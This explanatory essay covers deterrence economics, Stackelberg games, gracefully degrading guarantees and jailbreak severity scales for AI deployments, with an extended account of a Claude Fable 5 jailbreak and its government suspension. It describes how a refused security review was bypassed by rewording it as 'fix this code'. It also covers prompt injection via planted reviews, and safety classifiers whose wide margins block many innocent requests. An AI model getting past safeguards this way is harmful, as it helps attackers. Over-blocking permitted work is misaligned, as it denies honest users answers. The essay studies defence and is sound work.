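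In its example, an audit covers 8 of a firm's 20 controls and finds a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, so the chance of finding a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. A provider that reviewed 8 in 20 integrators every quarter with the same accuracy would exceed the 20% threshold in the first round, but would need 11 rounds, or nearly three years, to reach 98%.

### What a dishonest integrator can lose

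The loss L combines several real consequences. This is how it might add up in the invented example:

| Consequence | Established retailer | Stolen identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | $120,000 in lost profit while it rebuilds its service on another model | $1,000 to replace the account |
| Forfeited deposit | $30,000 | None |
| Liability | $50,000, from a 10% chance of having to pay $500,000 | None |
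| Total | $200,000 | $1,000 |

The threat of prosecution is harder to quantify because it varies between attackers. It is serious for a shop owner whom the police can arrest, but weak for somebody working for a foreign government.

All of these except the deposit depend on the provider knowing who the customer is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could check the identity of customers who want dual-use capabilities, as banks must, and penalise jailbreaks and account sharing. A deposit works even if the customer gives a false name, and the provider can choose how large the deposit is. At a detection rate of 20%, L has to be more than four times g.

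But a $200,000 deposit would exclude most new companies. Penalties also hit honest integrators whom the provider wrongly accuses. If that happens to one in 1,000 each year, an L of $200,000 costs honest integrators an average of $200 a year each. And a firm can't lose more than it owns, so a $5 million court judgment deters a company with $10,000 in the bank no more than a $10,000 judgment would.

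### Committing to inspections in advance

Suppose a review costs $500, always detects abuse, and prevents $25,000 of harm when it does. If no integrator cheated, the provider would save money by never reviewing, but then integrators would gain by cheating. When each side must act without knowing what the other will do, the equilibrium is for the provider to review 20% of accounts and for 2% of integrators to cheat, since neither side then gains by changing. On average, the provider spends $100 per account on reviews and suffers $400 per account in undetected harm.

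The provider does better if it publicly commits to reviewing slightly more than 20% of accounts, chosen at random. Cheating is then unprofitable, so no rational integrator cheats, and the cost falls to about $100 per account. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The provider has to keep reviewing even after years without finding any abuse, because the reviews deter it.

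Stackelberg security games extend this to a defender with many targets and too few guards to protect them all. The attacker knows how often the defender protects each target but not which ones the defender will protect on a given day. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such games to plan patrols, and that this saved the US government over $100 million.

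A provider could use the method to divide its reviews among customers. Suppose it has 1,000 customers building coding agents, who could each gain $50,000 from abuse, and 1,000 online shops, who could each gain $5,000. Any customer caught abusing the system would lose $200,000. Deterring the coding customers takes a review rate just above 20%, and deterring the shops takes one just above 2.4%, so about 225 reviews deter both groups. A provider that reviewed everyone at the same rate would need about 400.

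### Games about AI misuse

Kim and colleagues propose using these games to audit the human feedback that trains models, to assign reviewers to subjects such as medicine and law, and to decide which model should handle which task. They report no experiments. They note that the payoffs are hard to estimate and that AI models have a vast, open-ended range of tasks, whereas earlier security games had a fixed list of targets, like those at an airport.

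Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate when an attack on an AI system stops being worthwhile. The defender first chooses how quickly to find flaws (a rate m) and how quickly to repair them after a break-in (a rate μ). The attacker then decides how much effort to buy. The best choice is none at all when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is what a working attack earns per day, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and r is the rate at which a unit of effort finds the flaw. Suppose a jailbreak earns $10,000 a day, and a unit of effort costs $1,000 and would find the jailbreak in 100 days on average. The right-hand side is then 0.1. A provider that takes three days on average to repair a flaw must find it within about 3.3 days on average to deter the attacker. If repairs take one day, it can take ten days to find the flaw.

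Their model also shows that a defender may reasonably decide not to deter. With these numbers and a fixed repair speed, full deterrence is worth buying only if raising m by one unit costs no more than five times what the defender loses per day of compromise. Suppose raising m by one unit costs $50,000 and a successful attack does $20,000 of damage a day. If the provider bears all the damage, the limit is $100,000 and deterrence is worthwhile. But if the provider bears only $2,000 a day and strangers bear the rest, the limit is $10,000, and the provider will stop short of full deterrence. For G1 (no substantial help with a serious cyberattack), most of the damage falls on strangers. Liability would close part of this gap by making the provider pay for more of the damage. Majumdar and Chavan's results come from mathematics and numerical examples, not from measurements of what real attackers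 earn or spend.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI company moves first by deciding when to release a model that can find software flaws. The company can give the model to defenders before everyone else. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start was calculated to be 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. The paper assumes an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible at any cost, which overstates the harm because an attacker who weighed costs would attack less. The 24-week figure is also rough, because the estimates of what each model can do came from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts.

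Smaller-scale games model single conversations and planted text. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats a jailbreak attempt as a tree of alternating moves. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) studies content providers who manipulate AI search engines to rank higher. Where technical defences achieve little, it recommends spending on economic deterrence and reputation systems. These measures could deter some breaches of A3, the assumption that text the agent reads is information and not commands. For example, a hotel that hides instructions in its own reviews can be identified and penalised in the rankings, unlike the stranger who emails the retailer.

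### Self-interested and malicious parties

Designers of distributed systems, in which many people's computers provide a service together, use the Byzantine-altruistic-rational model to distinguish three types of participant. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when cheating would pay, rational ones cheat when it pays, and Byzantine ones may do anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Older designs recognised only correct and Byzantine machines, and typically worked only if fewer than a third were Byzantine.

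Suppose 100 people store backups of one another's files. Five want to destroy data, and 60 would delete other people's files to save disk space if nobody checked. A designer who counts all 65 as Byzantine can't build the service. But if the penalty for deleting files outweighs the benefit of the disk space saved, the 60 will keep the files, and the design has to withstand only the other five.

A provider could sort its integrators in the same way, using inspections and deposits for the self-interested and safeguards for the malicious. It would then need to withstand far fewer determined attackers. But a backup service can tolerate five bad machines because the other 95 hold good copies. Honest customers don't protect a model in this way, so a single malicious person can still make G1 fail.

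### People whom the incentives don't reach

Deterrence works best on businesses with a name, assets and a reason to keep their accounts. It also works on many of the retailer's ordinary customers, since someone with a ten-year order history is unlikely to risk it for a $40 credit. It works less well on some of the people most likely to do serious harm.

The provider may be unable to put a dollar value on what an ideologue gains from an attack. The activist who attacked European political parties using stolen API keys was apparently not trying to make money. If someone values an attack at $5 million, an L of $200,000 deters them only if the provider catches more than 96% of attempts. There may be no L high enough to deter someone who is willing to go to prison.

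Throwaway accounts keep L low for everyone else. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that defences which track a user across sessions assume a stable identity, such as an account. It suggests that providers make disposable identities more expensive, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. If a new identity cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold in the inspection game would fall from 98% to 83%, which is still very high. If an attacker uses a stolen API key, the key's owner faces the ban.

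The provider also has to guess the payoffs, and they change. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simple model in which an attacker has to recover the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. These costs are fairly large, so most attacks are profitable only if they reach many victims. Anything that makes attacks cheaper to build or more lucrative per victim raises g. If g doubles to $100,000 while L stays at $200,000, the required detection rate rises from 20% to 33%, and a provider that still catches 25% no longer deters attackers, even though its own system hasn't changed. The provider can allow for this by assuming a high g, but it then needs more reviews and larger deposits.

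Finally, an attacker who is deterred from using one model can move to another, and some models are much easier to jailbreak than others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which two competing AI companies choose between strict and loose safeguards. If only one is strict, most of the malicious users and the high-paying borderline customers go to the other, which is the worst outcome for the strict company. Each company does better with loose safeguards whatever the other does, although both would rather both be strict than both be loose. The scenario is a test question for AI models and doesn't measure how many attackers actually switch.

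Easy alternatives make deterrence look more successful than it is. An attacker who could earn $30,000 with a rival's model will leave once the expected gain from this one falls below $30,000. With g at $50,000 and L at $200,000, that happens when the provider catches 8% of abusers, compared with 20% if the attacker has no alternative. The provider records the same fall in abuse whether the attacker gives up or switches to the rival. This hardly matters to the retailer under G2 (no refund outside policy), because it keeps its money when a thief goes to another shop, but it matters a great deal for G1, because the victim of a cyberattack is no safer if the help came from a different model.

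## Guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation

Guarantees based on attacker classes or incentives lapse entirely if an attacker is even slightly stronger than class B, or stands to gain slightly more than the provider assumed. The third reply to hostile users is to let the guarantee weaken gradually, so that a small breach of the assumption removes only a small part of it. Engineers call this graceful degradation. For example, when an engine sensor fails, many cars limit their power so that the driver can still reach a garage.

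### Contracts that keep promising something

A designer can write several contracts for one component, each with a looser assumption and a weaker guarantee than the last. The component must meet all of them:

A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₃, G₁ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₃, and M ∩ Aᵢ ⊆ Gᵢ for each i

If the environment breaks A₁ but still satisfies A₂, the component must guarantee G₂, whereas under a single contract it could do anything. Tung Phan-Minh and Richard Murray build a theory on this idea in *Contracts of Reactivity* (2019), with components that react to failures at run time. In the garage of robot valets, a flat tyre would break the first assumption, and the other valets would then have to keep to a longer maximum waiting time. The designer has to anticipate the failures, because the component can still do anything if a failure breaks even the loosest assumption.

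Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider avoid the extra contracts by changing the logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about runs, such as "every email is harmless". Ordinarily, one harmful email makes that statement false. In their *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), the statement can hold to different degrees:

1. Every email is harmless.
2. Every email is harmless from some point on.
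3. Harmless emails never stop coming, though harmful ones may keep coming too.
4. At least one email is harmless.
5. No email is harmless.

"If A, then G" is fully true only when G holds to at least the same degree as A. So if harmful emails eventually stop, wrong refunds must eventually stop too. This requirement rules out an agent that keeps issuing wrong refunds forever after a single hostile email. It doesn't limit how many wrong refunds the agent issues before it stops, which is what the retailer would most like to know.

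*Resilience to Intermittent Assumption Violations in Reactive Synthesis* (2014), by Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, shows how to construct programs that keep their guarantee through up to k breaches of their assumptions and regain their full tolerance once the environment has met those assumptions for long enough. Ehlers and Topcu had hardware glitches and unusual operating conditions in mind. Random glitches seldom exceed a well-chosen k, but an attacker who learns that an agent tolerates three hostile messages will deliberately send more than three.

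Control engineers have a stricter condition, which limits the damage for a breach of any size:

d(output, G) ≤ γ × d(environment, A)

Here d is the distance from a set of acceptable behaviours, and γ is a fixed number called the gain. While the environment satisfies A, the right-hand side is zero and the output must satisfy G exactly. The amplifier that assumes |i| < 2 and guarantees o = i meets the condition with γ = 1 if its output stays at 2 when the input rises further. At an input of 2.1, for example, the environment is 0.1 outside A and the output is 0.1 too low. An amplifier that cuts out as soon as the input passes 2 does not meet the condition. At 2.1 its output is wrong by 2.1, which requires a γ of 21, and at 2.01 it requires 201. No fixed γ is large enough, because a tiny breach causes a complete failure.

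### A ladder for the refund agent

The retailer and its provider could write three contracts for the refund agent. The second would use a fallback model, which is less capable and takes over requests the main model shouldn't answer.

| Rung | Assumption | What the agent does | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attacker is stronger than class B | Answers freely and issues refunds of up to $50 | G1′ (at most a 1% chance of substantial help with a serious cyberattack) and G2 (no refund outside policy) |
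| 2 | Attackers may have any strength, but the fallback model adds little to the tools they already have | Sends technical questions to the fallback model, and pays refunds only to the account that placed the order | Little uplift for a cyberattack, and at most $500 a day in wrong refunds |
| 3 | Only the payment software and the retailer's staff work as intended | Offers a menu of fixed replies and passes every other case to staff | No help with a cyberattack, and no refund without a person's approval |

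The agent starts on rung 1 and moves down when a monitor or an outside report shows that somebody has got past its safeguards. Honest customers get slightly worse answers on rung 2 and have to wait for a person on rung 3.

An attacker may want to force the agent onto a lower rung. If one suspicious message put the whole service on rung 2 for an hour, they could keep it there permanently by sending one message an hour, much as false radio signals kept stopping Polish trains. The retailer should therefore move down only the conversation containing the message, and move down the whole service only for a bypass that other people could repeat.

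### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a provider and a government disagreed about how far down such a ladder a model should move after a bypass. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

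Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly warned the White House that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which retells reporting by Politico, says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

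Anthropic and US officials described the bypass differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called it narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass, and that applying such a standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026)). Another senior official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

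Officials also had an older grievance against Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story based on anonymous officials, reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos and later learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name. If this account is right, the officials were judging both the bypass and how far they could trust Anthropic's description of it.

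Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. An open letter asking the government to lift the order had 126 signatures when SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* appeared. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, assessed the research paper behind the order at Anthropic's request. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but had agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Some of the code had publicly known flaws, and the researchers had planted flaws in the rest.

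In its later account, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model produced code showing how to exploit one flaw. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

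The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

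By Anthropic's account, a tiny breach drew a total penalty. But an official who can't tell whether a bypass is tiny has a reason to assume the worst, and the order of 12 June offered no option between full access and none for foreign customers. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality, the partial ban became a complete one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, blames the lack of a standing process for assessing how severe a jailbreak is and responding in proportion.

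### The safety margin and who pays for it

Fable 5 already had a feature meant to make small breaches harmless. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably innocent, and Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier rates the danger of each request from 0 to 10 and blocks anything it rates 4 or higher, but real harm starts only at 7. The range between 4 and 7 is a safety margin. A jailbreak that lowers ratings by two points gets a 5 past the classifier, which is harmless, but a 7 is rated 5 and still blocked. Harm gets through only if a jailbreak lowers a rating by more than three points. Up to that limit, the margin does better than the gain condition requires, because the breach causes no harm. Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June reached only into the margin.

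The margin harms honest users whose requests score between 4 and 7. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and users had already complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Moussouris argued that nobody can remove the behaviour Amazon found without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking repairs, because the requests were defensive.

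A programmer whose request the classifier blocks by mistake still gets an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. But Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the new classifier does little to reduce what an attacker can get this way. That fits Anthropic's claim that the bypass gave no uplift, and it suggests that the repair mainly served to satisfy the government.

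The margin can be large, as it was for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody make a biological weapon. The classifier therefore also stopped people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks, and on 7 August it reported that biology requests now went to the fallback model about 85% less often in its tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the fallback, which for biology is now Claude Opus 5.

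That 85% cut came from a better classifier, which Anthropic says still catches harmful and dual-use research. So part of a wide margin makes an earlier release possible. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The burden of the early release fell on people with biology questions, while everybody else benefited.

### Two scales for jailbreaks

A ladder needs some way to decide which breach belongs on which rung. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with other companies. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators add up scores on four axes:

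- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Evaluators may raise the level, for example if no quick repair exists, but may not lower it.

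Amazon's finding is a good test of the scale. By Anthropic's measurements, widely available models could do everything that Fable 5 did in the report, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. The other axes then don't need to be scored, although discoverability would probably be high because anyone can type "fix this code". If an evaluator gave the finding just one point for capability gain, discoverability would count too. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the capability score is zero, and Anthropic, whose model was offline, supplied the main evidence for that score.

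In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. The paper recommends that a third party grade severity. In the Fable 5 case, the open letter supported Anthropic's view that other models had similar abilities, so the score of zero doesn't rest on the company's word alone.

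The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in the autumn. Kumari's *Explained* (November 2026) lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, evaluators score each from zero to three. The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the rating. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

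The expert's six-hour jailbreak of the retailer's agent might score as follows. Suppose it gets working attack code as good as an unprotected model's, but no other kind of help:

| Factor | Before publication | After somebody posts it on a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 |
| Sum, out of 12 | 8 | 10 |

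The sum rises by a quarter, from eight to ten, when a jailbreak that only a few experts could use becomes usable by anyone with an internet connection. The harm can rise by far more than 25%, so a retailer that used such a sum to choose a rung would have to treat it as a ranking rather than a measure of harm.

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools available when somebody scores it, so its score can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have scored high, since Anthropic assumes for the example that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

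This makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first, since blocking information that is in every scanner protects nobody. But if evaluators include an easily jailbroken rival model, such as Grok 4.5, in the baseline of existing tools, one careless company lowers the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks, even though the victims of cyberattacks are no safer. A provider could also keep a fixed record of what each jailbreak unlocked, so that a falling score doesn't hide a growing danger.

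CNAS proposes different axes, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Neither of the other scales has a separate score for depth, although it matters for hacking, which usually takes many steps.

### Repair time

The time a guarantee spends on each rung is easier to measure than severity. Suppose people find two serious bypasses a year, and each stays open for three days. The full guarantee for the retailer's agent is then false for six days a year, or about 1.6% of the time.

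Those three days have to include the time before anyone notices the bypass. If a provider needs 30 days to notice each bypass and three to repair it, the exposure is 66 days a year, or 18%. Repairing in one day instead of three would cut the exposure by four days a year, while noticing in ten days instead of 30 would cut it by 40.

The 1.6% may also understate the share of harm, because attackers who know about a bypass will choose the exposed days. Most of a year's successful attacks could happen in those six days. During a repair the retailer can move down to rung 2, which shortens the exposure but makes the service worse. Without a working middle rung, it would have to take the system offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. That model was exposed to the reported technique for about three days and then unavailable to customers for 19 days.

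Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of those 19 days the new classifier took, because negotiations with the government were happening at the same time. Published repair times would help integrators choose a provider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house collect jailbreak reports and publish how often each model has them, how severe they are, and how long repairs take.

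### Slopes and cliffs

G2 can satisfy the gain condition if the distance from A is the number of hostile emails and the distance from G is the money wrongly refunded. If the payment software allows at most one refund per email and none above $50, the loss can never exceed $50 times the number of hostile emails, so γ is $50 per email. The retailer can verify this without knowing anything about the attackers, and can lower γ by lowering the $50 limit.

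No such calculation is possible for G1, because nobody agrees on how to measure the distance between a harmless prompt and a hostile one. Amazon's researchers got a refusal when they asked for a security review and an answer when they asked for a repair. The two requests differ by a few words, and a security professional might use them almost interchangeably. The second request would be a very small breach if the measure were the number of words changed or the difference in meaning, and no breach if it were the sender's intent, since the researchers were testing the model.

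The severity scales don't supply the missing distance either, because capability gain and breadth measure the model's output, which is already the left-hand side of the gain condition. Putting them on the right-hand side too would make the guarantee circular, since it would limit harm only in proportion to harm. The attacker's effort is a better candidate because testers can measure it separately from the harm, in hours or dollars. The condition would then require that an attacker who puts in slightly more effort than the contract allows gets only slightly more help.

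The evidence is mixed on whether AI safeguards weaken in proportion to the violation. A universal jailbreak bypasses them across most of a field at once. FAR.AI's toolkit found none for Fable 5, but *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that even random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 in 1,000 attempts, so a sudden loss of protection doesn't always require a clever attacker. However, a test that counts only universal jailbreaks would miss partial ones and might make a gradual loss look sudden.

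Other results look more gradual. CNAS, citing Fable 5's documentation, reports that AISI's testers needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single replies and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones, and at the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A provider could perhaps promise that safeguards will weaken only in proportion to the violation when attackers haven't yet found a universal jailbreak, but the promise is wanted mainly as protection against attackers who have.

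The provider needs the lower rungs to handle attackers, and those rungs work only if somebody notices the breach. An undetected attacker faces the agent on rung 1, with its full abilities and a guarantee that no longer holds. Rung 2 therefore assumes both its stated condition and that the monitor has detected the breach. This is still better than assuming that the public behaves, because the provider runs the monitor and can test it by planting bypasses and timing the response. Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

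The government learned of the June bypass through Amazon, and nothing in Anthropic's published accounts suggests that its own monitoring had flagged it first. Outsiders will probably find many later bypasses too, but most developers make reporting difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for jailbreak reports, mostly under strict confidentiality agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.
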